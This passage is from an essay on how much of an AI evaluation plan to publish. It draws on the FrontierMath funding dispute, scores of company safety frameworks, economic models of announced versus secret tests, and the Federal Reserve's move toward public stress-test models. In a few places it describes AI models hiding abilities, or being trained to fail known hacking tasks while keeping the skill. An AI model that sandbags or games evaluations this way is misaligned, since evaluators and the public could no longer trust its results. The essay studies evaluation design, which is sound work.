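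A low score is reassuring only if a model needs the tested skill to do the harm. If the model could do the harm another way, failure on the test proves little. An engineer at a power company might point out that intruders could get into its control systems by tricking an employee into giving up a password, and that a model could help with this even if it failed every task in the invented plan. To make that objection, the engineer needs a description of what the test measures and why, but doesn't need to see the tasks.

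Barnett and Thiergart would release the assumptions for public scrutiny unless doing so would itself be dangerous, for instance by alerting attackers to a new method. Outside experts would then assess the justifications, and regulators could halt development if these were missing or inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially those about harm a model might do by itself, because it could find a route no human had thought of. Applied strictly, their rule could therefore stop much frontier development, which many people would reject.

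The case for publication doesn't depend on that rule, because readers who learn that a plan assumes something without evidence can give the result less weight themselves. Developers can only list the assumptions they have noticed, which is a reason to let many people read the list. The power engineer may notice one that neither the developer nor the institute's experts had considered.

### Who paid for the test and who has seen it

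FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a hidden conflict of interest in AI testing. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems under a contract that barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role without permission. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's presentation of o3 in December. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored a little over 25%, whereas Epoch put the scores of models such as GPT-4 below 2%. Epoch then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or who had seen them.

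OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about it. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. In a reply that appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them.

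The reply described a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, but according to Epoch's fuller statement, this set of 50 problems was not yet finished. OpenAI would own these problems too and would receive the questions, while Epoch kept the solutions. A developer that has the questions can pay its own mathematicians to solve them, so withholding only the solutions protects a test much less than withholding both. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out set.

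The statement also shows that much of the secrecy was Epoch's own choice. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company, but Epoch didn't tell many of them.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and one later result is some evidence that it did not. Tier 4 is a harder set of 50 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the other 48, with their solutions, while Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions for the remaining 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the 28 that it had (11%). If access had helped, the model should have done better on the 28. Eight solved problems are too few to settle whether access helped, and they are not evidence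 about o3's earlier score.

OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, and Epoch AI took no part. Epoch suggests that OpenAI's results may have differed from its own because OpenAI used better software around the model, used more computing time, or tested on 180 problems where Epoch used 290. An outsider cannot tell which of these mattered.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without waiting to be asked. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. Epoch also disclosed that the AI company xAI paid it to evaluate the model Grok 4. It said it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of how the model performs.

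Epoch has since built a benchmark that avoids the problem of access. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Anyone can read them, and a model has to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No sponsor can get the answers early, because nobody has them. The authors single out only one model's score, GPT-6 Astra's 3%. Few safety tests could work this way, because many measure whether a model can do something that skilled people can already do.

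The dispute over FrontierMath was about who paid for it, who owned the problems, who had seen them and whose permission Epoch needed before it could speak publicly. If OpenAI had agreed, Epoch could have published all these facts in November 2024 without revealing any of the problems. The case therefore strongly supports publishing the terms of an evaluation plan, but hardly supports publishing its tasks.

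### Promises and conduct

A company's safety framework is the public document closest to an evaluation plan, so it gives some idea of what outsiders can check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, where 0% means the framework does not mention the subject and 100% means it makes an exemplary commitment. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

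Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it had committed to giving summaries to the public and its own staff, and to informing its board and the government. OpenAI and Microsoft both scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% for "aiming" to inform authorities of certain serious findings, but it did not commit to publishing results. All 12 companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

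Because this count is zero, a reader of the frameworks has no assurance that a critical report would appear as written. But the researchers read only the frameworks, and a company could make such a promise elsewhere, for example in its contracts with the embedded evaluators that some developers now host. The zero also does not mean that any company has suppressed a report.

The scores also measure only what companies wrote, not what they did afterwards. A company that publishes detailed promises scores well even if it breaks them, and careful internal practice doesn't raise the score of a company whose document is short. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped the company G42 write its framework, which came third,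 so readers can take that into account.

Because companies published their frameworks, outsiders could see their promises change. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final version, published in August 2025, dropped the specific thresholds and a commitment to external testing of safeguards, and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for when AI research sped up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version refers only to "historical rates".

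A company may have good reason to make such changes, for example if it learns that a threshold was badly chosen. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether they learned something or lowered their standards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but it explained its reasons at length, so even people who disagree with them know what changed and why.

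Publishing a vague promise achieves much less. Most of the frameworks say the company "may consider" major steps like pausing development, or use similar phrases, and nobody can show that a company failed to consider something. Vagueness also weakens the law. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

The invented plan, with its fixed threshold of 100 tasks, is easier to check. To check it, an outsider would need to know the threshold, the final score, how many tasks were discarded and the date of any change to the plan, none of which reveals a task.

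### Review by a trusted third party

A common reply is that the developer and the institute could show the whole plan in private to a trusted third party, who would check it and publish only a conclusion. This is a reasonable answer for errors in the tasks. Epoch fixed a large part of FrontierMath without making it public, and OpenAI's engineers could have found the same faults in secret tasks if somebody had given them access.

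A reviewer inside the company can also see things that no published plan would reveal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with strong practices but thin documentation from one whose documentation is strong but whose practices are poor. On some criteria, the paper gives credit for outside audits even where a company has made no firm public promise. Publication and private review therefore serve partly different purposes, and a developer that publishes its whole plan may still need a reviewer to confirm that it followed the plan.

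With a private review, though, the public has to trust that the reviewer looked in the right places. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which examines how researchers check the validity of benchmarks, warns that an audit that looked at the wrong thing can produce the same numbers as one that found no problem. Careful reviewers can also disagree. In the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro, reviewers started from the same 286 tasks, but one review classed 200 as broken and the other 249. A single private reviewer would have produced only one of these figures, and readers would not have known that equally competent people might arrive at the other.

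It is harder to find an independent reviewer than a competent one. In the FrontierMath case, Epoch was the trusted third party that held the problems, tested models from many companies and published the results. But the company that presented the most striking score had paid for the test, owned the problems and controlled when Epoch could disclose this. Mathematicians who worked on the benchmark did not know about the arrangement, and the public had no way to find out. Another reviewer would have helped only if that reviewer had been free to speak publicly.

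The scope of a review also matters. The version of Anthropic's policy scored by SaferAI promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had completed every required step without judging whether its thresholds were sensible or its safeguards worked. A developer can also choose a reviewer who lacks the expertise to object. The same doubts apply to a government reviewer if the government keeps its own rules secret, as the United States has done with its framework for testing models before release.

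Publishing the terms of the review would reduce how much the public has to take on trust. Readers could learn who the reviewer was, who paid, what the reviewer saw and was asked to judge, and whether the developer could change the report. They could then tell a thorough review from a formality, but they still could not correct the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer misses the 33 hacking tasks that reject every correct solution, nobody outside can find them until the institute releases the tasks.

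## Weighing the two costs: economic models and the precedent of bank stress tests

Economists studying tax audits, school examinations and bank supervision have modelled a choice much like the one between publishing and withholding an evaluation plan. In those settings, people also have a reason to do well on a check without doing what it is meant to encourage. The models cover how much safety work a developer decides to do before the test, which evidence about leaked benchmarks leaves out. Bank supervision also offers a real case, since the US Federal Reserve kept the details of its test for large banks secret for more than a decade and has now decided to publish them.

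### Announcing what the test will cover

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, starts with police on a road. A city has *Z* miles of road and *G* officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of *K* if an officer is there. When the officers' positions are secret, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is *G*/*Z*, so the expected fine is *KG*/*Z*. The driver obeys the limit everywhere if that is more than *V*, and speeds everywhere if it is less. When the city announces the positions, drivers slow down on the *G* watched miles (as long as *K* is more than *V*) and speed on all the others. Announcing therefore works better when

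*KG*/*Z* < *V* < *K*

and secrecy works better when *KG*/*Z* is greater than *V*.

For AI evaluations, areas of risk replace the miles and tests replace the officers. In this example, an evaluator can test 20 of 100 areas, safety work costs the developer 1 per area, and a test always exposes an area where the developer has done no work.

| Cost of failing in one area | Expected penalty per area under secrecy | Areas that get work under secrecy | Areas that get work if announced |
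|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 100 | 20 |

Suppose an evaluator will test 20 of 100 areas, and the developer doesn't know which. If the penalty for failing is 4, the developer expects to lose 4 × 20/100 = 0.8 by neglecting any one area. The work in each area costs 1, so the developer neglects them all, and the evaluator would do better to name the 20 areas. If the penalty is 6, the developer expects to lose 1.2 by neglecting an area, so it does the work everywhere. The break-even penalty *K* is 5, because 5 × 20/100 = 1. More generally, *K* is the cost of the work in one area multiplied by the number of areas and divided by the number of tests, so an evaluator who cannot raise the penalty can run more tests instead. With a penalty of 4, the developer breaks even at 25 tests, and 26 random tests would lead it to do the work in all 100 areas.

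The evaluator can also announce a pool of areas and draw the tests from it at random. Lazear gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one interstate. With a penalty of 4, the evaluator could announce that all 20 tests will come from a list of 79 areas. The expected penalty on each listed area would be 4 × 20/79, or about 1.01, which is just enough to make covering it worthwhile for the developer. The developer would then cover all 79 listed areas, compared with none under full secrecy and 20 if the evaluator named the exact areas. It would neglect the 21 unlisted areas, so the evaluator should leave the least dangerous areas off the list.

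These results assume that every area costs the same. If half the areas instead cost 0.5 and half cost 2, and failing still costs 4, secret testing secures the 50 low-cost areas because the expected penalty of 0.8 is more than 0.5. That is better than the 20 that announcing would secure, even though the penalty is below 5. An evaluator who knows which areas are high-cost can secure 75 by spreading seven secret tests over the low-cost half (an expected penalty of 0.56) and drawing the other 13 from a published list of 25 high-cost areas (2.08). Lazear similarly concludes that teachers should be specific about difficult material and vague about easy material, since students will study something hard only if they are fairly sure it will be tested.

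In the economic model, a test's only value is the work it encourages. Lazear mentions that tests also provide information and sets this aside, but information is the main purpose of an evaluation before release. With a penalty of 4 and secret tests, the developer does no safety work and fails in all 20 tested areas. The evaluator then knows that the AI model is unsafe and can block its release. With announced tests, the developer passes in all 20, and the evaluator learns nothing about the other 80 areas. Similarly, in Lazear's tax example, secret audits can bring in more money than announced ones even when they deter nobody, because the cheats pay fines. An evaluator who can block a release therefore has a stronger reason to keep tests secret than the break-even calculation shows.

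### When secrecy makes people too careful

In Lazear's model more caution is always better, but in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) a bank can be too cautious. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society gains from that choice only if the asset would perform well enough. A bank that buys the risky asset passes the regulator's test if the estimate is above a pass mark. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost.

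If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, the bank games the test by buying the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows that the regulator has overrated the asset. Secrecy stops this, because a bank that knows its asset is bad also knows that it will probably fail the test. But secrecy can discourage the bank from buying good assets.

Suppose a bank gains 1 from a set of loans if it passes the test and loses 2 if it fails. It will lend only if it thinks its chance of passing is above two thirds. Even if the bank knows the loans are sound, it won't make them if the regulator, relying on a rough estimate, would pass them only 60% of the time. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If a lower pass mark raises the chance of passing from 60% to 70% for the sound loans and from 30% to 45% for some bad ones, the bank will make the sound loans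 and still avoid the bad ones. Leitner and Williams prove that when the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy is always better than full disclosure.

Partial disclosure is sometimes better than full disclosure or full secrecy. Under partial disclosure, the regulator tells the bank only whether the regulator's estimate is above or below a certain cutoff. A bank that hears "below" expects to fail and avoids the risky asset, while one that hears "above" takes more risk than it should. This is worthwhile when the bank has a large appetite for risk, because full secrecy would then restrain it only if the regulator failed many sound assets. Leitner and Williams therefore combine partial disclosure with a hard test for banks with a large appetite for risk, and secrecy with an easy test for banks with a small one.

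The regulator must be able to commit to its disclosure rule in advance. Otherwise, it may have to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing. Secrecy also loses its advantage, and full transparency is better, when one pass mark has to serve banks that differ greatly. The same would apply to an AI statute that set a single threshold for all developers, but not to an evaluation plan for one model, because the parties can choose a threshold that suits it.

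A developer may remove a useful ability from its model because it can't tell whether the ability will count against release, much as a bank may refuse to make sound loans. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers. Making the test easier is a less attractive remedy for AI than for banking, at least where wrongly passing a model could lead to thousands of deaths. Describing the tested ability more precisely might reduce the developer's uncertainty with less risk.

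### Hiding how much each criterion counts

An evaluator can also publish every criterion and hide only how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, study an employer who wants effort on two tasks from a worker who knows better than the employer which task is easier. Leitner and Williams summarise the result as showing that, under certain conditions, the employer gains by choosing at random between two incentive schemes.

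For example, a developer might have 10 units of effort to divide between two kinds of safeguard. Each unit earns a point, and the evaluator triples the points for one of the safeguards. If the developer knows which one, it puts everything there and scores 30. If it doesn't know, putting everything into one safeguard scores 30 or 10 with equal odds, an average of 20, while an even split always scores 20. A developer that dislikes risk therefore splits its effort, which is what the evaluator wants.

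If one safeguard is slightly easier, so that a unit of effort there earns 1.1 points, concentrating on it gives an average of 22 points, against 21 for the even split. A cautious developer may still give up one point for certainty, but it would not split its effort evenly if one safeguard were much easier. Hidden weights therefore work best when the developer has only a weak preference between the tasks and is clearly averse to risk. They also matter more when the evaluator needs both tasks done, because doing one well cannot make up for neglecting the other.

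A plan for evaluating dangerous abilities may have no scoring weights to hide. If hacking and biological weapons each have their own threshold, a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on the other, so the developer has to attend to both. Separate public thresholds would then serve the same purpose as hidden weights, and outsiders could check them.

### How well the models fit AI developers

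Some of the assumptions carry over easily. Developers know their models better than outside evaluators do, and they sometimes have commercial reasons to release a model when society would prefer them to wait. An evaluator can test only a small part of what a model might do.

The assumption that a test always exposes neglect doesn't carry over to AI models. A model may fail a task because the testers did not draw out its full ability, or it may hide an ability it has. If a test exposes a neglected area only half the time, a penalty of 6 has the same effect as a certain penalty of 3. Under secrecy, the expected penalty falls from 1.2 to 0.6, no area gets work, and the break-even penalty doubles to 10. Announcing still gets work done in 20 areas, because the expected penalty of 3 in each exceeds the work's cost of 1. By this calculation, unreliable tests strengthen the case for announcing.

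However, Lazear also assumes that passing an announced test requires the real work. This is true of a spelling test, because a student who learns the announced words does know them. But a developer might train its model to fail a known set of hacking tasks while leaving the ability in place, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. If that costs 0.3 per area and the safety work costs 1, a developer that knows the tasks can pass in all 20 areas without doing any safety work. For AI, this is the most serious weakness in the case for announcing, but it applies mainly to announcing the tasks themselves. An evaluator can name the 20 areas and still withhold the tasks, so that the developer has to prepare for the whole of each area.

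Drivers in Lazear's model know the fine exactly, but a developer may not know what will happen if it crosses a threshold, particularly if the policy lets its own executives judge whether a score is "sufficiently below" the line. A developer that expects to face the consequences only half the time will treat a penalty of 6 as 3, which is too low for secret testing to work. Publishing the threshold and the consequences makes it harder for the developer to escape the penalty quietly. This can make secret tests more effective, which is a reason to publish the terms while keeping the tests secret.

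All three models assume that the party being assessed knows the terms. Lazear's taxpayers know how likely an audit is and how large the fine will be. In Leitner and Williams's model, the bank knows the pass mark before it invests, and the regulator announces its disclosure rule in advance. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model, the worker knows which schemes the employer might choose. The economic case for secrecy therefore applies only to test content and does not justify a developer or an institute in also hiding the threshold, the consequences or the number of tests.

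The simple models also have only one round of testing. Real developers can usually repair an AI model and try again, which reduces the penalty for failing. Suppose a developer that fails in an area loses 1 to the safety work it had skipped and 1 to the delay. With 20 random tests, the expected penalty for skipping an area is then 0.4, which is less than the 1 needed to do the work in advance, so the developer does better to wait and see which areas the evaluator picks. To prevent this, the retest has to include new areas as well as the ones that failed.

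Lazear assumes that the work each area requires is independent of the others, but one safeguard, such as a filter on a model's answers, may cover many areas. This reduces the work needed for the next area, which favours secrecy. A developer that cares about safety for its own sake will also do some of the work without a penalty, as Lazear's motivated teachers do. Banks have to take the regulator's test, but a developer that deals with an institute voluntarily can refuse a test it considers unfair. Nobody has measured the penalties and the work required well enough to say which side of the break-even point AI developers are on, so the economic models are more useful for comparing designs than for choosing between total secrecy and total publication.

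### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them. Before the financial crisis, their regulator used a stress test, which estimates losses in an imagined downturn, to calculate how much capital (roughly, shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they needed. The regulator published the whole test as a regulation, including its equations and scenario. The test failed to detect the companies' capital shortfall, and in September 2008 the government took control of both.

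Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, studied why the test failed by examining the part that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Either fault was enough to make the test greatly underestimate losses.

Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board and formerly its vice chair for supervision, uses this case as a warning in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). He argues that the test became formulaic and failed to keep up with growing risks, and that the Fed's own test could go the same way if every change needs public consultation. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the faults that Frame and colleagues found were old numbers and a mild scenario, not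 gaming, and a secret test can have both. Because the scenario was published, outsiders could have compared it with the housing market in 2006 and found the problem, but publication did not make the regulator fix it.

The slow part was probably the legal procedure for changing a regulation, which an evaluation plan need not go through. An institute can publish its plan and keep the right to change it at short notice, as long as it publishes each change with a date and a reason.

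### From secret models to public comment

The Fed's stress tests began in 2009, when investors did not trust banks' own accounts of their losses. Regulators tested 19 institutions and found that 10 needed a total of $75 billion in new capital. They published the scenario, the basic method and the result for each bank. According to Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, this openness was essential to restoring confidence, and nine of the ten found private funding within six months.

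The later annual tests relied mainly on the Fed's own models, which project losses from a scenario and a bank's data. The Fed described these models only broadly. In a 2016 speech that Leitner and Williams quote, Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said that full disclosure would let banks arrange their portfolios around the model's weak points. From 2019 the Fed published more about certain equations and key variables, and showed how its models would treat hypothetical sets of loans.

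In 2020 the stakes became more direct. The Fed introduced the stress capital buffer, an extra capital requirement based on each bank's result. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

The capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. If the test projects that this ratio will fall by 3 percentage points and the dividends come to 0.5 points, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5%. An error in a secret model could therefore raise a bank's legal requirement, and the bank would be unable to find the error.

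Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024. That month the Fed promised to publish all the models that determine projected losses and revenues and to take comments on them. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, describes the promise in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). In October 2025 the board voted 6 to 1, with Barr dissenting, to seek comment on the models, the framework for designing scenarios and the next year's scenarios. It posted the detailed documentation of the models the same day (*Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), so the models became public before anyone could comment on whether they should.

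On September 30, 2026, the board approved the final rules, again by 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will invite comments on its scenarios every year, and on any major change to its models. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the final rules largely match the proposals. From 2028, the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two results. Waiting until then ensures that the average uses only models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

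Banks keep their existing buffers until 2027. regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) quotes Bowman explaining that the Fed wanted to correct any deficiencies in its models first, using public comments. The Fed still ran a test in 2026 but did not use the results to set new requirements.

### Barr's objections and the banks' case

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) makes ten objections to the October 2025 proposals. Several concern gaming. Banks could move into assets whose risks the published model underestimates, or temporarily change their balance sheets to lower their projected losses. If many banks chose the same assets, the financial system would become more fragile. Banks might also put less effort into studying their own risks and rely on the Fed's model, a result Barr calls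 a "model monoculture". Barr points out that the Fed acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

In the September speech, Barr had described an actual case of gaming. In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the hedges offered little real protection, because they would have become extremely expensive to maintain as a recession approached.

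This shows that banks will game a stress test if they can, but they did it while the Fed's models were largely secret. They only needed to predict the general shape of the scenario, and the Fed always assumes that unemployment peaks at 10% or more. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining the banks. A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, says that examiners can guard against gaming of the new test in the same way, by watching for changes in portfolios. An AI evaluator who has a model for three weeks is much less able to guard against gaming this way.

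Other objections concern the comment process. Barr expects banks to complain about whatever makes the test too harsh and say nothing where it is too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken it. AI developers have the same incentive when a test measures dangerous abilities. Independent commenters can correct for this only if they have the expertise and the time. Barr also doubts that the Fed's staff can publish models and scenarios, answer comments and run the test every year.

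The October proposals also changed the models themselves, and some of Barr's strongest numbers concern those changes rather than publication or comments. Barr calculates that three of the new models would have raised banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about a percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. Barr doubts that a fourth change, to the model of banks' revenues, would offset this for long. The Fed could have made the same changes in secret, but then few people outside the banks would have been able to discuss them.

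The banking associations that sued the Fed argue that its secret test violated due process and the act that governs how federal agencies make rules, according to a joint statement reproduced in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. They also expect public comments to improve the models. Bowman, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2025), complains of unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal. Another governor, Miran (2025), adds in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that disclosure makes regulators more accountable and their rules more predictable.

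These are good reasons for people outside the banks too, and they are consistent with the experience of AI benchmarks, in which outsiders found large numbers of faulty tasks. Predictability is the most doubtful of these reasons. According to Banking Dive, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide". A bank can reasonably ask to know the rules the Fed uses to set its capital requirement, but if it can work out its exact result in advance, the test no longer shows how the bank would cope with a surprise.

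Barr's alternative is to stop using the test to set capital requirements and to raise the fixed requirements instead. Banks would have less to gain by gaming the test, and the legal reason for publishing the models would disappear, so the Fed could vary them freely. In Lazear's terms this lowers the penalty, so the higher fixed requirements would have to make banks hold enough capital. Similarly, an AI institute could run exploratory tests with no consequences attached, which would give developers little reason to train against them, but some other rule would then have to require safeguards.

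It is too early to say whether publication has weakened the test. In the 2026 round, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, with every bank staying above the minimum. This fall of 1.6 percentage points is the smallest since 2020; the 2024 fall was 2.8 points. Barr predicted a change in this direction, but the Levy Economics Institute attributes it to higher projected revenues, in which high interest rates played a large part. The Fed had also changed its models, and Barr (2026) complains in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the changes made the test less severe. The 2026 results are therefore not enough to tell how much banks gamed the test, if at all.

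The two sides disagree about less than their language suggests. Barr compares publishing the models and scenarios in advance to "handing out the questions to the test", but he supports publishing the general method and each bank's results, as the Fed has done for years. Even the secret version of the test had a known pass mark. Because the Fed published both the pass mark and the results, its old secrecy is not a precedent for an AI developer to hide its thresholds or scores.

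The Fed's proposal could also limit gaming of the scenarios. The Fed would publish them by October 15, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and would base the test on banks' balance sheets at September 30 instead of December 31, as the ABA Banking Journal reports. A bank could then no longer rearrange its assets for that year's scenario after reading it, though it would still know the Fed's models. An institute could do something similar if the developer handed over a fixed copy of its model before the institute announced which areas it would test. The developer could not train that copy for the test, and outsiders could read the list while testing was under way.

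## Dividing the plan: which parts to publish, share in confidence or withhold

Truong and colleagues propose publishing a test's design and keeping its content private, as a compromise between open and secret tests. Keeping the questions secret prevents models from recalling answers, and publishing what the test measures lets outsiders judge what a score means. They examined five existing tests and found none that fully achieves this. One of the five, the face recognition testing run by the American standards institute NIST, keeps its images secret and publishes detailed reports. The table compares the other four.

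| Test | Questions | Design | Problem for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (American university entrance) | Secret | Published, with studies of what scores predict | Same secrecy would not stop a developer from logging questions |
| SEAL (the data company Scale AI) | Secret | Broad categories published, details hidden | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| HELM (Stanford University) | Published | Published in full | Developers can train on it |
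| Chatbot Arena (the research group LMSys) | Written by users during the test, released later | Published, including the ranking formula | Companies can enter many versions and show only the best |

The SAT comes closest to the proposal, but it is an easier case than a test for dangerous abilities. Its owner, the College Board, can compare scores with students' later grades and publish the result. Nobody can check a model's hacking score against real attacks it has helped carry out on power companies, so a public design will contain weaker evidence. The SAT also has no pass mark, since each university decides what score it wants, so it doesn't help settle whether a release threshold should be public.

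In Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The prompts are new, so developers can't train on them beforehand. But Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest. Truong and colleagues conclude that a test's content includes its ranking formula and reporting rules, and that these should be private too. Keeping them private is the wrong remedy for selective reporting, which is easier when outsiders don't know how many versions were tested. Requiring the organisers to publish every attempt would work better.

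A secret test can also come to differ from its published description. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports a simulation of 13 benchmarks in which the private versions weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones. On some benchmarks, this gave models credit for reasoning where the test was meant to reward knowledge, and scores rose although the simulated models had not improved. The researchers did not check whether any real benchmark has this fault, but the risk is a good reason for an institute to have someone compare its secret tasks with its published design.

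### Two meanings of "threshold"

Truong and colleagues propose hiding "scoring thresholds", which could mean the mark that a single answer needs to count as correct, such as seven points out of ten from a judge model. Hiding this mark makes sense because a developer that knows it and how the judge awards points can train its model to write answers that just reach it.

The phrase could also mean the result that determines what happens to the model, such as the 50% in the invented plan. The developer already knows that number, so hiding it would barely protect the test and would stop outsiders from checking whether the developer had kept its word.

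In an appendix, Truong and colleagues distinguish a hidden threshold from one that the evaluator has not yet chosen. They cite work by the economists Bernheim and Whinston, who showed that when a contract can't cover some of a party's conduct because nobody can verify it, leaving other terms open is sometimes better. For example, the institute may suspect that a developer trained its model to fail hacking tasks but be unable to prove it. If the model scores 49%, below a fixed threshold, the institute has to accept the release, but it could refuse if it had left the threshold open.

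However, an open threshold can also move in the developer's favour. If the model solves 102 tasks, the parties may settle on a threshold of 55% because they have seen that result. They can keep most of the benefit of flexibility by publishing a fixed threshold and letting the institute depart from the plan only to be stricter, and only if it publishes its reasons.

An institute could also fix the threshold and hide it even from the developer. Truong and colleagues cite a study by Ghalme and colleagues in which such secrecy can backfire, particularly when the evaluator does not know what those being evaluated believe about the rule. A developer that guesses the threshold is 30% may remove abilities that defenders need, while one that guesses 70% may skip safeguards.

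### What the testing institutes advise

*What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. It recommends that they at least explain what the test is for, how it works, which model they tested and with what settings, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest. Canada's industry department (ISED) published the paper in a series by members of the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which testing institutes in several countries cooperate.

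The guidance lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets that contain dangerous information, such as detailed answers about making weapons; findings about how to get around a model's safeguards, which attackers could use as instructions; and ordinary test questions, which may end up in training data if published. In place of a dangerous dataset, evaluators should publish how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

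What to withhold also depends on the audience. When an evaluation finds a flaw in a model's safeguards, the public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details to fix it. For test questions, developers should get the least access because they are best able to train on them. ISED therefore suggests that impartial third parties, including the network's members, keep the held-out sets.

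The guidance and the Stanford proposal differ on how much of the scoring to disclose. ISED asks evaluators to make clear what formula or code produces a score and what prompt any judge model receives. Truong and colleagues would hide the marking rule and the formula, though elsewhere they list "scoring criteria" among the things a transparent design should disclose. In the Terminal-Bench results, a model had absorbed rules from public grading scripts, which is a reason to keep the scripts and judge prompts secret. A formula that only counts solved tasks is safe to publish.

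According to the guidance, how much test data to withhold is an open question, but withholding will reduce contamination much only if the withheld proportion is large. Developers can use released tasks as patterns for synthetic ones. If the institute published 100 of its 200 hacking tasks, a developer could generate thousands of imitations that would also resemble the secret 100. Publishing only five tasks would give the developer far fewer examples to imitate.

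A small held-out set also gives an imprecise score. ISED asks evaluators to report a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if they repeated the test with other, similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Near a score of 50%, the interval extends about 7 percentage points either way with 180 held-out tasks and about 14 points with 50. An institute that published 150 of its 200 tasks would therefore have trouble telling a model at 40% from one at 50%.

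### Releasing everything, or only the verdict

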